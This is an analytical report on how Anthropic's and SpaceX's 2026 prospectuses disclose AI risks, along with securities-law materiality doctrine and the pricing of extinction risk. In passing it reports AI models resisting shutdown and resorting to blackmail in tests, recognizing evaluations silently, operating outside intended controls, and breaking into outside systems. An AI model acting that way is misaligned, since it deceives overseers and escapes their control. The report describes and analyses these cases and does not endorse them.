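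Anthropic wrote in the September draft that "potential model awareness of our evaluation efforts creates a significant limitation" when it assesses safety. The draft treats the limitation as already existing, but the word "potential" is odd because Anthropic's researchers had already found signs that its models sometimes recognize a test without saying so. Anthropic added that models can develop unexpected capabilities in training, and that it might not discover them until after release, when they had already caused significant safety incidents.

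These weaknesses matter to shareholders even if no catastrophe follows. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate question was what "model misbehavior" means for whether AI companies can scale. Anthropic's customers increasingly let its models act without supervision. They are unlikely to let them handle payrolls or hospital records that way if the developer cannot say how the models behave when they detect no monitoring.

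### AI that speeds up its own development

Anthropic stated as fact that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including its safety research. It warned that misaligned model behaviour inside the company could spoil that work, introduce weaknesses in its systems or in the training of later models, or leave models "operating outside of our intended controls", as Nolan quotes. Models might also pass on to their successors flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News. New models might arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them.

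The November amendment made this danger sound much closer. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes an addition about the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle catastrophic risk as its models improve. Based on internal estimates and expectations for future models, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Few risk factors contain a word like "imminently".

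Outside evidence arrived three days later from METR, a non-profit evaluator that had reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that METR thought AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Anthropic redacted much of METR's report, and McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the findings harder for others to check. He promised a further report in the coming weeks on where the company stood against its policy. METR's findings support the direction of the November warning but do not show whether Anthropic had reached the threshold.

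Rijo writes that reaching it would trigger extra safety rules, but investors should not assume this means a halt. Anthropic explains in the third version of the policy that overall catastrophic risk depends on several developers. It therefore separates its recommendations for the industry from the measures it plans to take itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, similarly concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

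Mowshowitz also reads recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as the core of Anthropic's business plan. He says the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement. If he is right, Anthropic was asking shareholders to fund a process that it had also listed as a danger.

### Misuse, lawsuits and insurance

Anthropic cited real cases when it warned about people misusing AI. It wrote that "bad actors have already conducted high-profile cyberattacks" with AI's help. It also described detecting a Chinese state-sponsored group in September 2025 that was using its Claude Code tool against roughly 30 targets worldwide. The group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic added that misuse in biology "could result in even greater harm", though no such case has been reported.

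Anthropic conceded that people may get round its automated filters and monitoring, and that these systems may go out of date or be disabled by accident. How thoroughly it checks a customer's identity also depends on how that customer gets access to its models, as NDTV Profit reports.

Harm of this kind costs shareholders money mainly through lawsuits. Anthropic said that people could sue it over harm its models cause, including bodily injury, damage to expensive equipment and the release of hazardous substances. A customer might sue even if it had configured and supervised the AI agent itself, and the law on automated systems that cause injury or create binding obligations is unsettled.

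Anthropic warned that after a catastrophic incident, no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have the capacity or expertise to provide adequate cover. The company would have to pay whatever insurers did not, and shareholders could lose everything they had invested. Anthropic did not estimate the exposure. It held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, according to figures quoted in thezvi. It could therefore afford $1 billion in property damage, California's threshold for catastrophic risk, but a loss too big for the whole insurance industry would have to be vastly larger.

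### The possible moral status of models

Anthropic raised the question of whether its models "possess or could develop forms of sentience or moral status". A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake. Anthropic reported existing internal debate on the question but did not claim that Claude is conscious. It also warned that a change in public or legal opinion could force it to treat its systems differently.

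New regulation, public pressure or advocacy might then restrict Anthropic's operations, according to IBTimes UK. Anthropic said it might also adopt protections beyond those required by law if it judged them necessary. It mentioned possible disputes over consent, welfare and "digital slavery". The risk to shareholders doesn't depend on whether the models are sentient, because a legislature that wrongly believed they were could still restrict their use.

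### Safety, speed and commercial pressure

Anthropic warned that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that do not take them. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* explains that this would hurt because more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. In the September draft, Anthropic called its safety work "resource-intensive" and the returns on it uncertain, but did not say how much it spent. It described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as inherent to staying at the frontier.

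Anthropic also gave the reverse warning, quoted by Mills, that its models' capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. The two warnings are compatible, because precautions can drive customers away and still be inadequate. But an investor can't tell from them whether Anthropic would delay a launch to finish a safety check.

Anthropic's contracts make delay expensive. According to the National Law Review, the company estimates that it may owe $150 billion to $175 billion under contracts that set no fixed sum, on top of the $895.4 billion in commitments it disclosed in November. It must make many of its payments for computing capacity regardless of how much it uses. Mills adds that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others. Such a company can still withdraw a dangerous model, but it would have to keep making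 these payments while its revenue fell.

A training run can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic wrote that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). A run may take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars. The warning includes no example of a run that had failed or fallen behind.

Anthropic had already lost business over one of its safety policies. After it refused to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, President Trump said in February 2026 that he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Department of War then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September,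 and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan reports that the company warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. It also warned that its public positions on AI safety could provoke political backlash or disproportionate regulation.

### Who controls the company

Public shareholders will have little say in how Anthropic deals with these dangers. Anthropic calls its governance structure "novel" on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. That purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

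The Long-Term Benefit Trust and Anthropic's seven founders hold most of the power over the company. The trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters through a single Class F share, which also lets them decide who fills the remaining board seats. They sold about 23.6 million ordinary shares in the offering, worth nearly $2 billion at the final price, without reducing their voting control.

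According to IBTimes Australia, the arrangement ends if the number of founders in the company that holds the Class F share stays below three for 90 consecutive days. After a 450-day transition, Anthropic then cancels the share without payment.

Under this structure, shareholders cannot vote out the board, whether they think it is launching too slowly or risking a catastrophe. They have to trust the founders and the trustees. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust would do much about safety in particular. He writes in thezvi that it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and that the founders and employees acting together could overrule it.

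### Candid or muted

Most reporters were struck by Anthropic's frankness. Mills called the filing an "unusually candid warning" and wrote that no company in modern history had warned of existential risk in such extreme terms. Wang and Soni thought that few companies, if any, had ever told investors their technology might cause human extinction. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. He called this a governance issue that could have consequences for society. Jay Ritter of the University of Florida, who studies IPOs, noted that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

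Mowshowitz had nearly the opposite impression of the prospectus. He complained in thezvi that existential risk appears "briefly only in the passive voice" and that Anthropic treats most alignment problems as prosaic. He thinks the company wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible, so it played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

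The central warning supports Mowshowitz's complaint. Anthropic attributed the concern to people inside and outside the company without saying that its executives shared it. Evan Hubinger publicly admitted that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. An investor would learn far more from that admission than from the warnings reporters quoted, which stop well short of it. The complaint is weaker for the passages on oversight, where Anthropic wrote about its own models, often in the present tense, and admitted things that a company trying to sound normal would leave out.

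The disagreement arises partly because each side compares Anthropic's prospectus with something different. It is startling compared with other companies' prospectuses but more restrained than what Anthropic's own staff post online, especially about how likely its leaders think a disaster is.

Investors still paid more than the top of the price range. The expected valuation had fallen from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion by late October, but Yeni Şafak attributes the fall to slowing growth and competition from cheaper models. The share price cannot show whether buyers considered the warnings about catastrophe and accepted the risk, or never read them.

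## What do other AI companies tell investors?

Most large American companies now warn investors about AI, but mainly about lawsuits, regulation, competition and damage to their reputation. Warnings like Anthropic's are rare. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, told investors in 2026 that its rockets could kill people, but its business risk factors do not mention AI threatening humanity or models resisting shutdown. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2025) examined the AI warnings of 50 companies, including Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and found none about dangerous AI capabilities.

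### The spread of AI warnings

Microsoft's annual report of August 2018 contained one of the first AI risk factors published by a large technology company. Microsoft warned that algorithms might be flawed and datasets biased, and that "inappropriate or controversial data practices" could make people less willing to accept AI. Alphabet warned in February 2019 that products using AI could raise ethical, technological and legal problems and so reduce demand. Both companies were concerned with products that work badly or cause offence, and neither described a system that might act against the people running it.

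Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched more than 30,000 annual reports on Form 10-K, covering 2020 to 2024, for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% to 43%, and most of the increase came after 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. The researchers checked 385 matches by hand and found only two that had nothing to do with AI. They did not measure how many relevant passages the search missed, so the true share may be slightly higher.

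Most of these warnings were short, and companies averaged 2.7 sentences each on AI risk in their 2024 reports. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business. Some of these companies may worry about rivals' AI or AI-assisted hackers, while others may have added a warning only because other companies did.

Large companies were quicker to add warnings. The Conference Board (2025), a business research group, counted AI risk disclosures in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 of the largest listed American companies. The share of companies disclosing them rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in filings available by 15 August 2025. The Journal of Accountancy gives the 2024 figure as 58%. Most of the filings behind the 72% figure cover the same financial year as those behind the 43% found among companies of all sizes. A later Conference Board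 count, *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*, put the share at 83% as of December 2025 and found disclosed AI expertise among only 2.7% of S&P 500 directors.

No SEC rule caused this increase. According to The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026), American companies have come to disclose about as much as European companies, more because of market pressure than detailed regulation.

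### What the warnings are about

Fortune (2025) reported on a Conference Board survey in which 38% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a reputational risk from AI and one in five an AI-related cybersecurity threat. Forty-five companies cited the risk of adopting AI badly, for example by promising too much, and 42 cited risks from AI that deals directly with consumers. Eighteen cited security risks from suppliers. Fortune does not list catastrophic harm among the categories.

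Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found a different order, with legal and competitive risks well ahead of reputation. The two results are compatible because the Conference Board counted privacy, bias and competitive threats under reputation, while the academic study had separate categories for them.

The academic study also gives the best available estimate of how much of this writing concerns catastrophe. The researchers chose 50 companies: the ten largest listed American technology companies, 20 companies picked at random, and 20 that first mentioned AI as a risk in 2024 but did not describe it as part of their business. Two researchers independently labelled 444 sentences about AI risk. They agreed 93% of the time on whether a sentence concerned harm to society, and settled the rest by discussion.

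They then sorted the societal risks using a taxonomy that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere had built from more than 60 earlier frameworks. None of the 444 sentences fell into its category of dangerous capabilities, which covers abilities that could let an AI system cause mass harm, such as deceiving people, developing weapons or copying itself. None concerned risks from interactions between AI systems either, although the attack on Hugging Face less than two years later involved hundreds of cooperating agents.

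Finding no such warnings in a small sample does not show that none of the 7,000 companies gave one. If one company in ten had, a random sample of 20 would still have missed them all about 12% of the time. The taxonomy also puts AI-assisted cyberattacks and AI-assisted weapons in one category for malicious use, so a company could have mentioned weapons in passing without changing the result. Sampling error does not affect the result for the ten technology companies, because the researchers examined all of them. But the annual reports they read covered 2024, before Anthropic published its blackmail results and before the break-ins of 2026.

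### The largest technology companies

The ten technology companies wrote much more about AI than the others. On average their reports contained 17 sentences about legal risk, 11 about competition, eight about harm to society and two about reputation, with some sentences counted under more than one heading. Many of the sentences on competition were about the huge and uncertain investments needed to keep up.

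When these companies did mention harm to society, they tended to attribute it to someone else, such as a customer who misuses a model or a supplier of faulty data. They rarely acknowledged their own part in building the systems. Meta, for example, warned that it might lack "insight into, or control over, the practices of third parties who may utilize" AI technologies. It was vaguer about its own work, saying that developing and deploying AI involved "significant risks" and that there was no assurance AI would improve its products or benefit its business.

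Companies outside the technology industry were often more open about the limits of AI. Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies, an investment fund, told investors that neither its manager nor the businesses it owns could fully validate how AI turns inputs into outputs. Cognizant, which provides technology services, said the cost of testing AI for security, accuracy and bias could affect its profit margins. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that fear of legal liability may discourage companies from admitting technical limitations. That fear would probably be strongest at companies that build the models, because a plaintiff could quote their admissions against them.

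### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX is the closest comparison with Anthropic because both train frontier models and went public in 2026. SpaceX acquired xAI, which develops the Grok models, in February. SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026) became public on 20 May, and its *S-1/A*, the second amendment, followed on 3 June. Wang and Soni reported that risk factors took up about 38 of the 277 pages in the main body. That is 14%, compared with 31% in Anthropic's September draft.

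AI was a major business for SpaceX despite the difference in length. In 2025 the company put 61% of its capital spending into AI, and its AI business had an operating loss of $6.4 billion. By the third quarter of 2026 that business, now called the superintelligence division, brought in $7.56 billion of SpaceX's $14.58 billion in revenue, according to Financial Express' *SpaceX's AI boom pays off* (2026). Much of this came from renting computing capacity to other companies, including Anthropic, so the figure overstates how much SpaceX earns from its own models.

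SpaceX was specific about harm that had already brought it legal trouble. It warned that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode carried a higher risk of explicit, exploitative or abusive content. It disclosed that authorities in several countries were investigating allegations that people had used its AI products to create sexual images of others without their consent, or sexualized content representing children. It said it faced lawsuits over the same allegations and had previously lost access to certain markets. It also mentioned an Irish inquiry into Grok's use of personal data and an American inquiry into chatbots that act as companions to children.

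As of December 2025, SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, some of which could arise from complaints about Grok's images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. Investors can therefore put a rough upper limit on what SpaceX had reserved for this kind of AI harm, but they have no comparable figure for a more serious accident.

The passages that come closest to describing loss of control are brief. SpaceX listed "AI deception" among many risks, between sycophancy and consumer protection, without explaining whether it meant models deceiving people or people using AI to deceive others. A few weeks before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, SpaceX warned that its AI products might cause "unauthorized access to" users' computer systems, but it did not suggest that a model might do this against its operator's wishes. It also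 presented public opinion as a danger to the business, saying that restrictions or unrest could follow if people perceived AI as very disruptive to society.

SpaceX listed California's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act as examples of regulation that could raise costs, delay new systems or force it to change its products. It did not mention the catastrophic AI risk that both laws are meant to prevent.

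SpaceX's prospectus describes possible space disasters in detail but leaves out mass-casualty AI accidents. Under a heading about "human injury or death", the company explains that its reusable vehicles will fly over populated land for extended periods and could break up or scatter debris. It also warns that an attack on its satellites could set off a chain of collisions and make some orbits unusable. The difference may be due to experience. Rockets have a long history of failures, including SpaceX's own, and aviation regulators investigate them, while nobody has yet had to account for a mass-casualty AI accident.

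SpaceX told investors that there might be further risks it was unaware of or believed were "not material". It could hardly have been unaware of the risk of human extinction from AI, because its chief executive, Elon Musk, has publicly estimated its likelihood. Read literally, the statement means that SpaceX omitted this risk because it had judged it immaterial. But companies routinely include this sentence, so it doesn't prove that anyone at SpaceX considered whether the risk was material.

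Published evidence also showed that SpaceX's own Grok models had resorted to blackmail and resisted shutdown in the 2025 tests. SpaceX could fairly reply that the settings were artificial and that it had since released newer models. Anthropic could have said the same about Claude Opus 4, but it chose to warn investors about blackmail and resistance to shutdown.

Timing explains part of the contrast with Anthropic. SpaceX's prospectus predates the break-ins that came to light in July, while the public version of Anthropic's came out three months after them. SpaceX could revise its warnings later, for example in its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to 30 September. But timing does not explain why SpaceX left out the 2025 test results, which were public well before its offering.

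Some of SpaceX's wording also came from other companies. Its prospectus repeats word for word both Microsoft's 2018 phrase about controversial data practices and the phrase Meta had used about third parties, which SpaceX applies to its own technology. Lawyers reuse language that has caused no trouble elsewhere, which makes filings easier to write and defend. As a result, a danger missing from older filings is likely to be missing from new ones until some company discloses it.

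| Filing and date | Catastrophic harm named | Loss of control or resistance to shutdown named | Past incident named | Safety spending quantified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, prospectus, October 2026 | Yes, including existential risk | Yes | Yes, four break-ins | No |
| SpaceX, amended prospectus, 3 June 2026 | Deaths from rockets, but no catastrophe from AI | No, though it lists "AI deception" | Yes, misuse of Grok and resulting investigations | No figure in the business risk factors |
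| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, annual reports for 2024 | No warning about dangerous capabilities found by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | Not reported separately in the study | Not reported separately in the study | Outside the scope of the study |

### Developers without an American prospectus

OpenAI would be an even better comparison with Anthropic, because both companies do little besides developing and selling AI. In September 2026 the law firms Cooley and Wachtell were working on OpenAI's planned share sale, but investors were still waiting to see how the firms would describe the risk of extinction, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). The column offered satire instead, including a spoof warning that the company might be unable to rule out the collapse of civilization.

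The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Hong Kong's rules governed their prospectuses, so Item 105 of Regulation S-K did not apply.

### Why a large company might leave out an incident

Meta has acknowledged break-ins by its models, while the evidence about Google is less direct. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, could disclose any such incidents to investors in their quarterly reports for the period to 30 September. Each company had to do so only if the information was material or if its existing statements would otherwise be misleading.

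If Alphabet or Meta left an incident out, the most obvious reason is that the incident was small relative to the company's revenue. In 2024, Alphabet had revenue of about $350 billion and Meta about $165 billion. California's threshold for catastrophic risk is $1 billion in property damage, which equals 0.3% of Alphabet's revenue and 0.6% of Meta's. An accident could therefore count as catastrophic under state law and still be small relative to the revenue of the company responsible. The reported break-ins caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

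The SEC's rule on hacking does not close this gap. Since 2023, companies have had to report material cybersecurity incidents on Form 8-K, but the rule defines these as incidents that endanger the company's own systems or the information on them. A model could break into someone else's server without affecting its developer's systems. If OpenAI had been a public company, its July incident might have met the definition, because the models also breached OpenAI's own systems.

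Company lawyers could also argue that the break-ins happened in tests rather than in products, or that a general warning about AI errors already covered the break-ins. The second argument is weak for a company whose warnings attribute the risk to third parties, because the developer itself was running the model in these incidents.

A break-in may also harm the business by more than its direct cost. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic told investors a serious safety incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring "sweeping regulatory responses". If so, an incident could hurt companies that had no part in it. Nvidia earns most of its revenue from chips for AI data centres, so it would suffer if governments halted large training runs. SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic,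 and Anthropic counts SpaceX among its important customers. SpaceX warned that some of its computing customers depend on outside capital to pay their bills, but it did not mention that such a customer might lose its funding after a safety failure.

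## Does a catastrophe that would harm everyone matter to shareholders in law?

Item 105 covers only material risks, so a company could leave AI catastrophe out of its filing if a reasonable investor would not care about it. Someone choosing between two companies might ignore even the risk of human extinction, because extinction would wipe out every investment at once. The Supreme Court's three main decisions on materiality concern a takeover, a merger and a nasal spray, not a danger to everyone. They still support treating a developer's catastrophic risk as material, mainly because a lesser disaster could ruin the developer while other companies survived.

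### Importance to a reasonable investor

The definition comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC Industries, and the two companies asked TSC's shareholders to approve a sale of its assets to National. Northway, a TSC shareholder, complained that the document sent to shareholders omitted signs of National's control, such as that National's president chaired TSC's board.

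A lower court had sided with Northway, reasoning that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this bar too low, because managers afraid of being sued over small omissions might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". The Court required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important, even if it would not have changed their vote. In other words, a reasonable investor must be likely to see the fact as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information.

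The Court refused to rule that the missing details were obviously important, partly because the document had already disclosed that National owned 34% of TSC and that five of TSC's ten directors were National's nominees. The same reasoning limits what an AI developer must add about extinction. Anyone who follows the news knows that some researchers fear it, so another sentence saying so would barely change the total mix of information available to shareholders. Unpublished test results could change it a great deal, as could an internal estimate of the risk far above the public ones.

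### Probability and magnitude

The leading decision on uncertain events is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, which made materials for the steel industry, issued three statements in 1977 and 1978 denying that it was in merger talks, even though it was talking to Combustion Engineering. Combustion offered $46 a share in December 1978. Shareholders who had sold before the announcement sued.

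Basic argued that merger talks become material only when the two sides agree on price and structure. The Court rejected this and adopted a test from an earlier appeals case, under which a court weighs the probability of an event against its magnitude "in light of the totality of the company activity". It also approved Judge Henry Friendly's observation that a buyout is the most important event in a small company's life because it ends the company, so merger talks can be material early on even though most of them fail. A disaster that ended an AI developer would be at least as important, and its shareholders, unlike Basic's, would not be paid $46 a share.

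The Court judged probability by what people at the top of a company do, such as passing board resolutions and instructing bankers. For AI, similar evidence might include a board's decision to halt a training run because of danger. A junior employee's remark would presumably count for less.

NYU Law's summary of *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* gives the test as probability multiplied by magnitude, but the Court wrote of "balancing" the two. The difference matters for extreme events because, if magnitude means lives lost, multiplication could make almost any chance of extinction seem overwhelming. But a shareholder's financial loss can't exceed the investment, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction reduces the investment's expected value by at most a millionth.

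### Evidence that falls short of proof

A company might also argue that the evidence of danger is too weak to matter. Matrixx Initiatives did so when investors sued it for not disclosing medical professionals' reports that people using its Zicam nasal products had lost their sense of smell. The products brought in 70% of its product revenue, according to Davis Polk's *Decision in Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano Rejects Bright-Line Rule*. Matrixx argued that the reports were not statistically significant, meaning they did not show that chance was an unlikely explanation.

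In *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the company. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Determines Materiality Standard* explains the Court's reasoning that doctors and regulators act on evidence that is not statistically significant, so investors sometimes would too. The mere existence of reports of harm is not enough. A court must find "something more" in their source, content and context, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Supreme Court Noses the Door Open a Bit Wider for Plaintiffs*. The decision left companies without a clear cut-off, and Brecher wrote in the subtitle of *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* that it threw corporations "off the scent" of a definition.

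An AI developer therefore can't dismiss an alarming test result just because it comes from 20 runs. A report from a government laboratory carries more weight than an anonymous post, and a break-in at a real company is better evidence of commercial danger than blackmail in a fictional office scenario. It also matters how much the company depends on the product, as Matrixx depended heavily on Zicam and Anthropic depends on Claude.

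*Matrixx* is less helpful on extinction. The investors in that case based their claim on reports of injuries from a product already on sale, whereas no past cases support forecasts of extinction.

A company may lawfully stay silent about even a material fact if no rule requires it to disclose that fact. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Lines Materiality Test* quotes the Court's remark that companies can control what they must disclose "by controlling what they say to the market". Item 105 removes much of that control by requiring companies to discuss their material risks even if they have not already raised the subject.

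### The effect of a small annual chance on a share

As a hypothetical example, suppose an event has a 10% chance of ending a company within ten years, and the risk is the same every year. The annual risk is then about 1.05%, because a 98.95% chance of surviving each year gives about a 90% chance of surviving all ten.

A simple way to value a share is to divide next year's cash flow by the gap between the discount rate (the yearly return investors require) and the cash flow's growth rate. With a gap of 4 percentage points, the share is worth 25 times next year's cash flow. A constant yearly chance that the company will end acts roughly like an increase in the discount rate. If it widens the gap to 5.05 points, the share's value falls by 21%, to about 19.8 times next year's cash flow.

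| Chance that the company ends within ten years | Annual chance | Value as a multiple of next year's cash flow | Fall in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 25.0 | None |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 24.9 | 0.25% |
| 1% | 0.10% | 24.4 | 2.5% |
| 10% | 1.05% | 19.8 | 21% |

Few investors would dismiss a 21% fall, so an annual chance of about one in a hundred can easily be material. But the calculation assumes that the danger lasts forever and that the share price did not already reflect it. If the danger vanished after ten years, the share would lose only about 8%.

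If the same risky technology also added 1.05 percentage points to the company's annual growth, the faster growth would offset the loss, and the share would again be worth about 25 times next year's cash flow. The danger would still be material, because a buyer who knew about the growth but not the danger would pay too much.

Information about a possible disaster can matter even if the disaster never happens. The SEC made a similar point in *Basic*, where it told the Supreme Court that the possibility of a merger may be important to investors immediately "even if no merger" takes place.

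### Why extinction is so hard to price

The illustration leaves out what happens to everyone else when the company ends. Mowshowitz remarks in thezvi that Anthropic's stock and bonds "perform identically" if the company kills everyone. The same is true of any other asset. Buying a supermarket's shares instead of Anthropic's gives no protection from extinction, because the supermarket's customers would die too. Even if an investment paid out, no one would be alive to collect the money. If extinction lowers the value of all shares in the same proportion, it gives no reason to prefer one to another.

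This argument is mostly right, but it overlooks timing. Extinction deprives investors only of money they have not yet received. At an extinction risk of 1.05% a year, a payment due next year loses about 1% of its expected value, while one due in 20 years loses 19%. Companies that hope to earn most of their profits in the distant future, such as AI developers, would lose more of their value than companies that pay large dividends now. An investor who thought extinction fairly likely might also spend the money instead of buying shares.

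Neither point makes the warning very useful to an investor choosing between two AI developers with similar prospects. The investor faces the same danger whichever shares they own, and one person's purchase hardly changes it.

Investors' claims for compensation raise a related problem, because no shareholders or courts would remain after extinction. *Event Driven Suits and the Rethinking of Securities Litigation* (2023) describes a theory under which investors have a compensable injury if they bought shares at a price inflated by a misstatement and still hold them once the inflation has gone. Under this theory, investors could claim for their loss before any catastrophe if the shares fell on news that the danger was greater than the company had admitted. No court appears to have decided how to weigh a risk that would destroy the whole market along with the company.

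### Disasters the rest of the market would survive

A disaster that killed 60 people could count as catastrophic under California law while barely affecting the wider economy. The developer, however, could lose a great deal. Victims would sue it, and customers might move to a rival. A government might order it to shut down the model, or let it sell future models only under a licence with expensive conditions. The developer might also have to pay for much of the damage, since Anthropic has warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to provide adequate cover. An investor who owned shares in a supermarket instead would avoid nearly all of these losses, so information about these dangers can help investors choose between shares.

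Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, described the danger in similar terms before Anthropic listed. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, he called models going rogue a real investment risk, though more an operational problem than a science-fiction one. He said the risk grows as AI agents get more autonomy and access to real systems. It could hurt investors through legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower launches or lost trust among business customers. He saw computing power and energy as Anthropic's biggest hurdles.

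A forced shutdown could be especially costly for Anthropic because it would still owe many of its payments for computing capacity. If a shutdown would end the company, its share price could fall by the full 21% in the illustration as soon as shareholders learned of the danger, while the supermarket's shares hardly moved. Accidents of this kind are probably also more likely than extinction, although nobody has a reliable estimate for either.

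A share price can reflect only a limited amount of harm. Shareholders are generally not liable for a company's debts, so if the damage exceeds what the company can pay, the victims bear the rest. A disaster that costs ten times the company's value is no worse for its shareholders' investment than one that costs just enough to bankrupt it. A filing can therefore cover everything that matters to that investment and still include little about the scale of the harm to other people.

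### The investor who owns the whole market

Many people own shares through funds that hold hundreds of companies. If one company damages the others, these investors bear part of the loss even when that company profits. Suppose a fund has 1% of its money in an AI developer and 99% in other companies. The developer launches a model early, which raises its own value by 10% but lowers the value of the others by 0.2%. The fund gains 0.10% from the developer and loses about 0.20% on its other holdings. The launch therefore leaves the fund's investors worse off, although it would benefit someone who owned shares only in the developer.

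The law gives this interest little clear support. Item 105 concerns risks to "an investment in the registrant or offering", and in *Basic* the Supreme Court measured an event's magnitude against the company's activity. The wording of *TSC* is more open, referring to whatever a reasonable shareholder would consider important without limiting this to the company's profits. No court appears to have held that damage to the rest of a shareholder's portfolio makes a fact material when the company itself would not suffer.

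In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Delaware court rejected a related argument about directors' duties. A Meta shareholder had argued that the company's directors should have considered the harm Meta did to diversified investors' other holdings. The court dismissed the case, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that company. The decision did not concern disclosure, and Anthropic's directors have broader duties because they run a public benefit corporation.

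A fund that sells its shares in a reckless developer still owns shares in the companies the developer might damage. It could protect those investments better by keeping its stake in the developer and voting for more caution. Information about harm to the wider market is therefore most useful to shareholders with real voting power. Anthropic's public shareholders have little voting power.

Some investors might refuse to fund a potentially deadly technology at any price. Sommer (1975), then an SEC commissioner, recalled that until fairly recently people had generally judged materiality by the dollar effect on profits, assets or net worth. He worried that courts and the SEC might have "imperilled meaningful disclosure" by widening the concept. Under the older dollar standard, the diversified investor can at least claim a financial loss, which the investor with a moral objection cannot.

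### Probabilities that experts dispute

Some Anthropic staff put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, while sceptics consider it negligible. If the disaster would end only one company, as in the earlier illustration, a gap that wide would determine whether the risk was material, because a 10% chance would lower the share price by more than a fifth and a 0.1% chance would barely change it.

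Averaging expert estimates gives different results depending on the type of average. Suppose three equally credible experts put the chance at 10%, 1% and 0.1%. The ordinary average is 3.7%, which would lower the share's value by about 9%. The geometric mean, which gives less weight to the highest figure, is 1% and would lower the value by 2.5%. In *Basic*, the Supreme Court expressly declined to address other kinds of speculative information, such as earnings forecasts. It also cited with approval an advisory committee's view that materiality cannot be reduced to a numerical formula. Courts therefore have no set probability above which a company must disclose, and no rule about whose estimate to use.

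Disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is, on its own, is a poor reason not to disclose the risk. The Supreme Court has mocked the idea that investors are "nitwits" who cannot understand that a merger may fall through, and investors who can understand that can also understand a range of estimates. In a footnote to *TSC*, the Court said that even if the document's writers doubted whether National controlled TSC, their doubt would not excuse them from disclosing facts that obviously suggested control. By analogy, a developer that cannot estimate the chance of a disaster may still have to disclose what it knows about the danger, such as a serious failure in testing.

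The estimate made by the company's leaders probably matters most, because under *Basic* courts look to evidence from the top of the company. Their view would interest investors even if it were wrong, since it affects what the company launches and how much it spends on precautions. A court would have to reconstruct that view from what the leaders knew and did at the time, probably after something had gone wrong. Jurors who had just lived through a disaster might find it hard to believe that it had ever looked unlikely.

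## When does a risk warning mislead, and who is liable?

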